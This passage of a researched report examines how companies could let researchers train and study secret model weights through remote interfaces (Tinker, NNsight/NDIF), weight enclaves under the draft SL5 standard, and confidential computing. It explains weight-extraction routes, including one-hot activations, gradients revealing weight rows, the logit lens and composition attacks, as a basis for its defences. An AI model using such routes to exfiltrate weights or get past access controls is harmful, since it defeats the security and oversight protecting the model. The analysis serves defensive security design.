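| Compare | Subtracts the average score for that problem from each answer's score | – |
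| `forward_backward` | Sends the answers back with their adjusted scores and original log-probabilities | Runs the model on them and computes gradients for the adapter |
| `optim_step` | Sends settings such as the step size | Updates the adapter |

Suppose two of the eight answers to a problem are right. The average score is 0.25, so each right answer gets an adjusted score, called its advantage, of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The service then computes, over all the tokens in the answers,

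*Σ exp(ℓ_new − ℓ_old) × advantage*,

where *ℓ_old* is a token's log-probability when the model generated it and *ℓ_new* is its log-probability now. Training pushes this sum up, which makes the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The exponential is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It corrects for any difference between the copy of the model that wrote the answers and the copy in training.

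If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happened with half to three-quarters of the problems at each step of the tutorial's sample run. The average score rose only from 0.070 to 0.078 over the run's ten steps, so the run demonstrates the procedure but doesn't show that the model learned anything.

The researcher's machine never receives weights, gradients or activations. Each answer is at most 256 tokens long, so one step produces no more than 32,768 tokens. At four bytes per token number and four per log-probability, that is about a quarter of a megabyte. The researcher keeps the grading program and the correct answers, and can rewrite the scoring rule without asking anyone to change the service.

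### Loss functions of the researcher's own

The tutorial uses a loss function that is built into Tinker. A researcher who invents a new one has a harder problem, because a service that ran any loss function beside the weights could be made to return the weights. Tinker avoids this by never sending the researcher's function to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes the exchange:

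1. The service runs the model on the data and returns the log-probability *ℓᵢ* of each token *i* that the researcher asked about.
2. The researcher's machine computes the loss *L* from these numbers, and then *gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ*, the rate at which the loss changes with each of them.
3. The researcher's machine sends the values *gᵢ* to the service.
4. The service runs the model again and computes the gradient of the simple sum *Σ gᵢℓᵢ*, treating each *gᵢ* as a constant.

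By the chain rule, the gradient of that sum with respect to any adapter weight *θ* is *Σ gᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ*, which equals *∂L/∂θ*. The adapter therefore changes just as it would have if the service had run the researcher's function. The function can be as elaborate as the researcher likes. For example, it can compare two answers to the same question, which is how developers train models on human preferences.

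Using a function outside the built-in list requires an extra run of the model, which increases computation by half and can make the operation take up to three times as long. Thinking Machines offers to add generally useful functions to the list, which would avoid the delay. A company could do the same internally and have security staff review each addition.

The loss can depend only on the model's output probabilities. A researcher can't use these operations to train a model to avoid a certain pattern in its activations, because the activations never leave the service.

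### Waiting for shared machines

Every request crosses the network and then waits its turn. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that Tinker assigns training jobs to pools of machines that work in fixed cycles, and each cycle can serve several users' adapters. According to the company's 2025 documentation, a cycle lasted about ten seconds. A small batch takes as long as a large one, though the user pays only for the computing the batch needs.

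A program that waits for the result of `forward_backward` before it requests `optim_step` misses a cycle, so each training step takes three cycles instead of one. At ten seconds a cycle, 1,000 steps would take over eight hours instead of just under three. Sending both requests at once avoids the delay. The AI developer Nous Research went further and let sampling, grading and training overlap. In its small test, the model reached its best score in two minutes, compared with three for Tinker's standard program.

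Some of the delay is deliberate. Thinking Machines designed Tinker to complete as much work as possible, even if individual requests take longer. The company warns that a request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when the service is busy, and it advises users against setting their own time limits because cancelled and repeated requests add to the load. A company could shorten waits for its own researchers by keeping more machines free, but it would lose some of the benefit of sharing them.

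Redwood Research did not know whether training through such an interface uses more computing power overall than direct training. The round trips reduce efficiency, but batching many users' requests together increases it.

### Work that fits badly

The same operations can support full-weight training, which Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, a commercial service compatible with Tinker, offers alongside adapters. But each researcher then needs a complete copy of the model, and the machines can no longer batch different people's work together. The trained weights are also more sensitive. Fireworks AI, another provider, lets users export what they have trained, which is an adapter after LoRA training but the model's full weights after full training. A company with secret weights would have to block the export of full weights.

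Tinker also lets users download their adapters. Inside a company this would be risky, because an adapter is valuable to anyone who already has the base model, and because regular downloads of several gigabytes would make a theft harder to notice. Researchers rarely need the file itself, because when Tinker saves a checkpoint, it returns an address that their program can use to sample from the adapter or continue training it. A company could remove downloads and leave the rest of the loop unchanged.

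Research on new optimizers is less suited to this kind of interface, because the optimizer runs beside the weights and `forward_backward` does not return gradients. Tinker's users must choose an optimizer from the company's list when they start a run. In 2026 Thinking Machines added Dimuon, which reached a lower loss in fewer steps than AdamW, the common alternative, in the company's fine-tuning tests. A user with a similar idea could not have tested it through Tinker. Users also cannot test new architectures, because the service can only train models that its engineers have already built into it.

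Engineers who work on speed need to see details that the interface is meant to hide, such as how the service divides a model among chips and rounds numbers. These details can also affect other people's research. According to Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning can break down simply because sampling and training do their arithmetic slightly differently. The company now offers a loss function, StableReinforce, designed to prevent this. Tinker's users depend on the company to find the cause of such a failure because they can't look for it in the code, as researchers with direct access could.

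Redwood Research expects that most of this work can be done with small models or early checkpoints, provided these are weak enough to leave unrestricted. The engineers who build and repair the service will still need raw access to the real weights, so an interface reduces the number of people with that access but doesn't eliminate it.

### Use inside frontier companies

There appears to be no public account of a frontier company training its own secret models through an interface like Tinker. In October 2025, Redwood Research made an informed guess that 90% of the researchers at these companies who fine-tune models did so with scripts on machines that could read the weights. It also said that many company staff already knew of designs like Tinker's, so some companies may have built one without saying so. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, omits some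 details, partly to avoid revealing too much to attackers about the company's current protections.

The software is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Together AI's *API Reference* documents a training server that accepts `forward_backward` and `optim_step` as ordinary web requests, at an address its operator chooses. The server can train adapters or full weights. ModelScope, a Chinese model platform, runs a service that works with programs written for Tinker. A company would have to connect such a server to its own models, logs and access rules, and persuade researchers to move their existing code.

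AI agents could use the same interface. The service could let an agent that runs experiments call the training operations but not read the checkpoint, and it would log the agent's requests like anyone else's. As Shah and colleagues warn, a training interface can itself be misused, so a company would still have to monitor what people and agents train through it.

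## Studying a model's internals from a distance

A training service like Tinker is of little use for interpretability because it returns no activations. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) sorts research goals by the access they require and concludes that nobody can study a model's internal mechanisms through text inputs and outputs alone. Downloadable weights are sometimes enough, but some questions also require the training data or code.

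Some interfaces offer access between these two extremes, but the public ones serve open-weight models. A company that wanted one for its secret models would have to decide which experiments to support and how much data each could return.

### What interpretability researchers do

The simplest experiment is to run a prompt and read the activations at chosen points in the model. In a common variant, the logit lens, the researcher applies the model's final weight table to a middle layer's activations to see which word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

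Reading activations can show that a model has some piece of information but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change activations during the computation. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run into another. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The researcher prompts the model for the city of the Colosseum and, in a separate prompt, for the city of the Louvre. At the sixth layer, the researcher overwrites the activation for "Louvre" with the one for "Colosseum", and the model's answer about the Louvre changes from Paris to Rome. In steering, the researcher pushes the model towards a topic or behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers *v* to an activation, *h ← h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the push.

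Patching tests one location at a time, whereas gradients give an approximate answer for all of them at once. Let *m* be the result of interest, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". If *a* is the activation at some location in the Louvre run and *a′* is the corresponding one in the Colosseum run, replacing *a* with *a′* changes *m* by roughly

*(a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a*.

One backward pass through the model yields *∂m/∂a* for every location. This shortcut is known as attribution patching.

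Researchers also train probes on recorded activations to detect a single property, and sparse autoencoders on them to detect many features. Tracing a circuit means finding a small set of the model's parts that together produce a behaviour. Researchers usually do this by patching or removing many parts and keeping those that affect the behaviour.

Other researchers inspect the weights directly. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), for example, studies how fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Its method trains an adapter that gets the model to describe what the fine-tuning changed.

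### How a remote experiment runs

NNsight is free software that extends PyTorch, a library that many AI researchers use to build and run neural networks. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, hosts large open-weight models and runs NNsight experiments on them. In the original design by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, an experiment like the one with the Louvre has six steps:

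1. NNsight builds an empty version of the model on the researcher's computer. This version has the name and dimensions of every part but none of the weights.
2. The researcher writes code that refers to these parts, in the usual PyTorch style. NNsight doesn't run the code yet. It records each operation in a graph, which also marks where the experiment reads a value from the model and where it writes one back.
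3. The researcher can test the graph on placeholder values, which catches errors such as adding two lists of different lengths.
4. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as structured text, and NDIF passes it to the machines that hold the model.
5. The model runs on the prompts. Whenever it reaches a part that the graph refers to, the server carries out the recorded operations, and the model continues with the changed values. If several GPUs share the model, the server puts the pieces of the activation together first and divides them again afterwards.
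6. The server returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

A graph can't use a later activation to change an earlier one, because that would make the calculation circular. Otherwise it can combine any of PyTorch's 217 basic tensor operations, including those for gradients and training. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give sample code for training a probe on the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, with both the probe and its optimizer on the server.

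In *The Fabric*, NDIF recommends developing a method on a small model locally and then running the same code on a large one remotely. This would also suit a company, since researchers could debug their code on an open-weight model and use the secret one only for the final experiment. But the empty version of the model in the first step contains its architecture. A company that treats its architecture as a secret would have to give the parts neutral names and hide some of their dimensions, which would make it harder for researchers to understand what they were studying.

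### Speed, queues and available models

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 prompts, both on a machine reserved for one user and through NDIF.

| Model | Loading, own machine | Loading, NDIF | Patching, own machine | Patching, NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 0.4 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

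Loading a model through NDIF is fast because the model is already in memory. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a researcher using NDIF instead of their own machine saves about 43 seconds at the start but loses about 0.4 seconds on each run, so their own machine becomes faster overall after about 114 runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it becomes faster after about eight runs.

These timings don't include time spent waiting for other users' requests to finish. In a separate test with up to 100 simulated users, the typical response time rose roughly in line with the number of users, because the server ran their requests one after another. The designers planned to run several users' experiments together in one pass. Without that, a company with hundreds of interpretability researchers would need many copies of the model or face long queues.

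Running experiments on the server also avoids sending activations to the researcher's computer and back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' machines each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text generation, but Petals was much slower at patching because the activations had to go to the researcher's computer to be changed and then return.

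Splitting a model across GPUs makes these experiments harder to run, but not impossible. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) calls earlier methods for the logit lens and steering "fundamentally incompatible" with how large models run on several GPUs, and presents a system that handles models of up to 70 billion weights. "Fundamentally incompatible" seems too strong, since NDIF already hosted a 405-billion-weight model. NDIF's *Releases* (2026) also describe a December 2025 version of NNsight that works on several GPUs with vLLM, a common program for serving models quickly.

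NDIF is fairly small. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each. NDIF offered three sizes of Llama 3.1 and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1, the newest of the four models, released in January 2025. Researchers and students with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the service for free, and a web application called Workbench lets them run experiments without writing code. NDIF counts more than 110 published papers that used the service or NNsight.

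Some evidence suggests that interpretability researchers would benefit from a shared service even with unrestricted access to weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Since February 2023, 61% of the papers had studied only models that scored below 40% on a broad multiple-choice exam, although much better models were available to download. The typical model released in 2024 was ten times the size of the typical model studied in that year's papers, compared with less than three times in 2019–2020. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the engineering work that large models require. Researchers may also choose small models because they are cheaper and good enough for many questions.

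### A flexible interface or a safe one

A graph of mathematical operations is relatively easy to check. If none of the permitted operations can open a file or network connection, the graph can do little besides arithmetic on the model's numbers.

NNsight has since moved away from this design. NDIF (2025) announced that version 0.5 would let users "run any code" inside an experiment. In January 2026, Fiotto-Kaufman (2026) changed the format of remote requests to include the source code of the researcher's functions, which lets the researcher and the server use different versions of Python. The server still restricts the code, since NDIF's documentation from that month lists the Python modules that remote experiments may use. The November 2026 release of NNsight describes an experiment as "ordinary Python".

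This makes sense for NDIF, whose users want freedom and could download the weights anyway. It would weaken security for a company with secret weights, because a whitelist of Python modules is harder to enforce than a list of mathematical operations. A permitted module often contains an indirect route to a forbidden one, and an attacker who found such a route would have raw access to the weights.

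NDIF's protections also have a different purpose from preventing theft. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that users work with a copy of the model's weights so that one person's experiment can't damage the model for everyone else. Their project page even lists access to the weights among NNsight's features. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents the service as a way for researchers to change how a hosted model runs without taking custody of it, but a company that wanted this arrangement to protect against theft would have to remove the functions that read weights.

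A company could instead offer only ready-made commands. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, covers a lot with fifteen main commands, each a single line. They include commands for finding a circuit, testing whether it carries over to other tasks, and steering the model. The package runs on models that users load themselves, and its examples use small models such as GPT-2. If a company put similar commands behind an interface, security staff could examine each one once, and researchers could run them as often as they liked. But researchers with a new method would have to wait for engineers to add it, unless the company reviewed and ran submitted code.

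As a third option, the January 2026 version of NNsight lets the server pause, send chosen values to the researcher's computer, wait for the researcher's function to run there, and continue with the result. As with Tinker's custom loss functions, the researcher's code never runs on the machines that hold the weights. However, each pause requires a trip across the network, which is what slowed Petals down, and activations leave the protected machines.

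### Systems for companies' own models

Garçon, which Anthropic built for its own staff and described in 2021, appears to be the only publicly documented system for studying the internals of closed models remotely. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, it lets researchers inspect and change large models on a remote cluster by inserting any code they want. This makes it unsafe for several people to share one running model, so each user needs a separate copy, which is expensive.

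Garçon spared researchers the work of hosting a large model, but as described, it would not have stopped them from copying the weights. Anthropic may well have changed or replaced it since. No frontier company appears to offer outsiders an interface to the internals of its closed models. NDIF's designers encourage companies to adopt their system and say they could do so while keeping weights secret, but nobody has publicly shown that this works.

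### How activations and gradients can reveal weights

Calculating a weight table from recorded inputs and outputs, as described earlier, is easier if the interface also lets users change activations. A thief can then read the table column by column without solving any equations. If they set the input *x* of a multiplication *y = Wx* to 1 in position *j* and 0 everywhere else, the output *y* is column *j* of *W*.

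The logit lens could let a researcher recover the model's last layer, because it applies the final weight table to any list of numbers the researcher supplies. In the earlier hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, 16,384 such lists would reveal the whole layer. A safer version would accept only activations the model had just produced and return the few most likely words instead of all 100,000 scores.

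Gradients can have the same effect. Unlike the gradient for a weight table, the gradient for an activation contains the layer's weights:

*∂L/∂x = Wᵀ ∂L/∂y*.

If the researcher chooses the loss *L* to be a single output, *yᵢ*, then *∂L/∂y* is 1 in position *i* and 0 elsewhere, and the gradient with respect to *x* is row *i* of *W*. An interface that returned gradients at any point, for any loss, would therefore reveal the weights one row at a time.

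Limiting researchers to the activations between layers blocks these direct attacks but doesn't make extraction impossible. Someone who records what enters and leaves a layer could train a new layer to imitate it, which should be far easier than imitating the whole model from its text. How much data this would take for a frontier model is not publicly known.

Returning summaries instead of raw values gives more reliable protection. For example, a researcher might run attribution patching on a 20-token prompt, in a model with 100 layers that passes 10,000 two-byte numbers per token between them. The activations from both runs and the gradients take up 120 megabytes. But the researcher usually wants only the estimated effect at each of the 2,000 locations. If the server multiplies the activation differences by the gradients, it can return just those estimates, which take up eight kilobytes.

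An eight-kilobyte reply can carry at most eight kilobytes of weights, whatever method the researcher uses. At that rate, stealing a terabyte would take 125 million requests, or about nine million if the thief first compressed the weights fourteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model. A company would still need to limit the total for each account, since AI agents can send requests far faster than people, and NNsight already comes with instructions for coding agents.

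### Why sparse autoencoders have to train beside the weights

Patching and attribution need activations from a few prompts, but a sparse autoencoder learns from a huge number of them. Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and a company stores each in one byte, so that the whole model takes up one terabyte. Each layer again passes on 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each. Recording one layer then produces

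10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 kilobytes per token,

and a training set of a billion tokens produces

20 kilobytes × 1,000,000,000 = 20 terabytes.

The activations from this one layer would take up 20 terabytes, which is 20 times the size of the model, and they would exceed the model's size after 50 million tokens. A ten-gigabit connection could carry them all in about four and a half hours. But any limit on outgoing data loose enough to let the activations out would also let out 20 copies of the weights.

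The autoencoder therefore has to be trained where the weights are held. Usually, a researcher first extracts a dataset of activations and then looks for recurring patterns in it, as in *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models. Behind an interface, the server would instead produce activations, train the autoencoder on them immediately and delete them. The researcher would choose the text, the layer and the number of features, and would get back measurements of how well the training went and examples of text that activate each feature.

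Even the finished autoencoder may be too large to hand over, at about 40 gigabytes for a million features. A company could keep it on the server and let researchers query it, for example to find which features are active on a given prompt. Researchers who want to test a new type of autoencoder would still need to run their own training code where the activations are. The company could give them a separate confined machine that receives activations but has no access to the weights.

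Probes are much easier. A researcher who wants to detect lies might use 10,000 true and false statements and one activation from each. The activations would take up 200 megabytes and the trained probe 20 kilobytes. The server could train the probe and return only that. For convenience, some existing tools send the activations to the user instead. For example, lmprobe, a small program for training probes through NDIF, stores fetched activations on the user's computer so that later runs don't need the network. If the model were secret, this would leave its activations on researchers' laptops.

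### Which methods suit an interface

The table sorts the methods by how much data they return, what that data could reveal and how much freedom the researcher needs. The sorting is a judgement based on the calculations above, since nobody has published a trial with a closed model. The data sizes are for the trillion-weight model.

| Method | What the researcher needs back | How well an interface serves it |
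|---|---|---|
| Reading activations, including the logit lens | 20 KB per token and layer, or a few words | Well, for small sets of prompts |
| Patching and steering | A few numbers or some text | Well |
| Probes | 20 KB | Well, if the server trains them |
| Gradients | One number per location | Well for summaries, with difficulty for raw gradients |
| Sparse autoencoders | Measurements and examples of features | With difficulty, because the training must run beside the weights |
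| Circuit tracing | A list of parts and the strength of their effects | With difficulty, because it takes many runs and often needs points inside layers |
| Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning | A description or summary of the change | With difficulty, though more easily if the change is an adapter |
| Free inspection of weights | The weights | Not at all |

Research on weight differences shows why the work in the second-last row may still be possible. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* provides both the fine-tuning changes and the tools for interpreting them as adapters. An interface like Tinker could train and run both without releasing the base model. With full fine-tuning, however, the change is as large as the model, and the researcher could see only what the server calculated from it, such as how much each layer had changed.

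Researchers working at a distance cannot freely inspect the weights, so it matters how much they lose without that access. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) offers a little evidence. AI models audited neural networks that make clinical predictions. Some received the weights in their prompt but no tools, some received the weights and a calculator, and some received a calculator and only the network's predictions. The paper attributes audit performance to the ability to compute, not to weight access. However, the networks were tiny compared with a language model, and testing inputs may miss behaviour that appears only on rare ones.

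The paper also cites an earlier demonstration in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out what small networks do by reading only their raw weights. When it edited larger language models, however, Astra relied on code and repeated tests. If AI models learn to read the weights of large networks directly, a company that withholds weights from researchers and their agents will give up a more useful research method than it does today.

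## Isolated zones where only approved code touches the weights

An interface keeps researchers away from the weights, but the program behind it still has to read them, as does the code that trains a new model. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues puts all such code in weight enclaves and restricts what may run there. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, published version 0.1 in March 2026. It wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

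### A closed network with enclaves inside it

The draft describes two zones, one inside the other. The outer zone, the SL5 network, has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several buildings, including offices far from the data centre, connected by encrypted lines. Traffic on each line passes through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. Data from outside, such as a new dataset a researcher needs, first enters a separate staging area, where automated screening looks for malicious content and people review what the screening flags.

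Weight enclaves are smaller zones within this network. They hold the models that the company chooses to protect at SL5, along with every system that reads those models' weights directly. These systems carry out training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Less sensitive models stay in the wider network.

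### How research code gets into an enclave

Suppose a researcher wants to train a sparse autoencoder beside the weights of a protected model. Under a design like the draft's, the code would go through six steps:

1. The researcher writes the code in the wider network and tries it on a weaker model there.
2. Once it works, the researcher submits it for testing and review.
3. A build system turns the reviewed source code into the exact files that will run.
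4. An authorised signer computes a hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and signs it with a private key.
5. Machines in the enclave recompute the hash, check the signature with the matching public key and refuse to run anything that fails. The AI chips make the same check, even on the small programs that carry out single operations such as a matrix multiplication.
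6. The autoencoder trains next to the weights, and only the measurements and examples that the researcher needs leave the enclave.

A signature proves only that someone with the key approved these exact files, not that they are safe, so the protection depends on the testing in the second step. The draft requires testing that suits the threat from nation states, but its detailed guidance on testing covers only hardware, such as checks for counterfeit parts. It builds on a US government catalogue of controls that mentions manual code review, automated analysis and penetration testing as possible methods but doesn't specify how much of each a company must do. The draft therefore gives no basis for estimating how long approval would take.

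The third step also needs protection. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that an attacker who controls the build system can add malicious code after the review. One defence is a reproducible build, in which two parties build the same source code separately and check that they get identical files.

### Why the enclave has no live coding sessions

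The draft prohibits interactive coding inside weight enclaves. In a notebook or at a command line, a researcher chooses each command after seeing the last result, so every command is new code that nobody has tested. Signing the Python interpreter would not solve this, because a signed interpreter would still run whatever anyone typed into it, including a loop that copies the weights.

Researchers can still get quick answers from an already approved program. The draft allows API access across the enclave's boundary, so an approved interface like Tinker would still work as long as requests contain only data. NNsight's newer request format, which includes the researcher's own Python functions, would bring unreviewed code back into the enclave.

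In the wider network, the draft allows people and models to run code that humans have not fully reviewed, which is less dangerous because the protected weights are not there. The main use that Thiergart and colleagues describe is automated research, in which a protected model writes experiments and confined machines outside the enclave run them with limited privileges. The model could also send out only a high-level plan for weaker models to carry out.

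Prototyping outside the zone helps most when a researcher's methods work on any model. Someone studying a behaviour that appears only in the company's strongest model can debug the code outside, but can't see the behaviour until reviewers approve the code. If the first result suggests a different experiment, the new code needs approval too.

### Approved operations in a harmful order

An attacker may be able to steal weights by combining operations that are each harmless alone. Every language model needs matrix multiplication, for example, but someone who chooses the inputs can use it to read out a weight table column by column. An intruder who controlled the computer that sends instructions to a chip could do this using only signed operations. The draft calls this a composition attack and notes that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

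Thiergart and colleagues suggest two approaches. The chip's built-in software could accept operations only in an approved order, as in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC. Alternatively, a company could merge many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it can't leak weights, either alone or in combination with other kernels. The second approach would require no changes from the chip's manufacturer but would complicate the company's own software.

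The draft lists as an open question whether such checks are feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability looks like the hardest of the four. A training run repeats much the same sequence of operations many thousands of times, so a company could verify the sequence once. An interpretability researcher may read a different location or remove a different part of the model in each experiment, which changes the sequence.

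### Confidential computing and attestation

Code signing limits which programs run, while confidential computing protects the weights from other software on the same machine. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but the processor has to decrypt the file to compute with it. An administrator or intruder with full control of the machine could normally then read it from memory. Confidential computing sets up a hardware enclave, a protected area that even the operating system can't read. A hardware enclave belongs to one machine, whereas a weight enclave is a part of the network that can contain many machines.

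*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how an isolated zone works on a current AI server. The hardware encrypts the zone's main memory, the data and commands passing between the processor and the GPUs, and the traffic between GPUs. The weights must be readable inside a GPU for the calculation, so the GPU blocks the rest of the machine from accessing them there.

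Before a company sends weights to such a machine, it needs to know that the protection is on and which software is running. Attestation provides this proof. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip and publishes a certificate for the public key that belongs to it.
2. When the hardware enclave starts, each layer of software computes the hash of the next layer before handing over control.
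3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes, a random number that the checker has just chosen, and a new public key from the enclave. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
4. A key server compares the hashes with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the key to the weights with the enclave's new public key and sends it.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts work.

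The company can keep the encrypted weights on ordinary storage because the key server gives the key only to approved software. This makes the key server a target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the server belongs to a cloud provider, an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account can change the server's rules and decrypt the weights. They read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as requiring the company to create and keep the key inside a hardware enclave.

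Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. Research code inside the hardware enclave has access to the decrypted weights, so confidential computing doesn't protect against a researcher whose harmful code has passed review. It also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, whose lowest layers of software are secret, and no one else can rebuild them.

Physical attacks remain a weakness. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the makers of commercial AI chips exclude them from the threats they defend against. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing, and cold-boot attacks, which recover data from memory chips after a restart. *Attestable Audits* (2025) adds memory aliasing, in which an attacker makes two addresses point to the same memory. The draft standard therefore requires tamper protection for the chips,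 which may include erasing sensitive data when someone interferes with them. It also requires shielded racks that weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power.

### What the encryption costs in speed

Asad and Grunseid tested the same server with confidential computing on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports similar inference tests on a newer chip. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain read a model's activations with an interpretability tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

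| Work | GPUs | Cost of confidential computing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model | 4 B200 | 1.5% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model on more GPUs | 8 B200 | About 3% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model, short answers | 8 B200 | 14% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference with unadapted software, 8-billion-weight model | 1 B200 | 34–39% less output | Asad and Grunseid |
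| Inference, 397-billion-weight model | B300 | 1–7.5% less output | NVIDIA |
| Inference while recording activations, 744-billion-weight model | 8 H200 | 33% more time | McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Training in 16-bit arithmetic, 41-billion-weight model | 8 B200 | 13% more time | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training the same model in 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200 | 24% more time | Asad and Grunseid |

All three sources have a commercial interest in confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and NVIDIA makes the chips. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for Tinfoil, whose service Pour Demain used. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research, also found a small slowdown, with less than 1% added delay for a 32-billion-weight model given long prompts on an older H100 chip.

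The calculations inside the GPU run at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from communication, mainly the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command. One common inference program sends about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so the delays should add up to about 2.2 milliseconds. They measured an increase of 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

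Software can avoid most of the slowdown from encryption by recording the commands once and letting the GPU replay them. In a test program with 181 commands per step, encryption made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent every command, but only 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed a recording.

Interpretability tools often can't use this shortcut. The tool in Pour Demain's test, *vLLM-Lens*, inserts Python code that copies out activations as each layer runs, and a replayed recording would skip that code. The tool therefore switches recording off, which adds the extra delay to every command. Switching off recording without the tool caused a 33% slowdown on another model, compared with 38% with the tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest recording all the layers that the researcher isn't examining, but nobody had built this when they wrote.

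In training, most of the slowdown comes from encrypted traffic between GPUs, and software can't remove that part. Encryption also slows model loading. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it cut the rate at which data reached a GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those rates, loading a terabyte of weights onto eight GPUs in parallel would take 36 seconds instead of about two and a half. The delay hardly matters for a model that runs for weeks, but it adds up for a researcher comparing hundreds of checkpoints.

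### The trial by OpenMined, the UK institute and Anthropic

In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) and Anthropic tested whether two organisations could use a hardware enclave together, in a trial run by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The institute wanted to test a model on questions it would not show to Anthropic, and Anthropic did not want to hand over the weights. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that both sides used public stand-ins for their secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion weights, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset.

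Each side put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version that had the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. Both sides then reviewed the code, checked the attestation of a hardware enclave with one H100 GPU, and signed their approval. The model and the questions were sent to the enclave over encrypted connections, the code ran, and only the researcher received the results. The enclave then shut down. Neither side received the other's asset, although Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture.

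Proposing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the code and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent most of the rest reviewing code and checking certificates. (*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) gives the running time only as under two hours.) If every change took that long, 20 revisions to an experiment would take more than nine hours. Colleagues within one company could probably approve a small change much faster than two organisations trying a system for the first time.

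According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, a larger version would need many GPU enclaves to share the work, with some way to schedule it and divide the cost. They add that the timing of messages between GPUs could leak information about the model, and that researchers would need to write evaluations without seeing its architecture. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* still concluded that the method needed to become significantly more efficient before it would be practical for frontier models.

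In a second trial, which used real secrets, outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts, again on a single H100. They came from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the trial in August 2026.

The second trial also showed how hard it is to open a company's code to inspection. Google could show outsiders most of its code and hide the secret parts, provided the hidden parts called only approved functions that can't send data out. But rewriting Gemini's software to use only such functions was too much work for the project, so AVERI agreed to proceed without seeing all the code. Google's own services also checked the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google more than the design intended. Trask, Messing and colleagues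 call legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck, ahead of computing overhead. They add that models with trillions of weights will need clusters of confidential machines.

### Where the design runs into trouble

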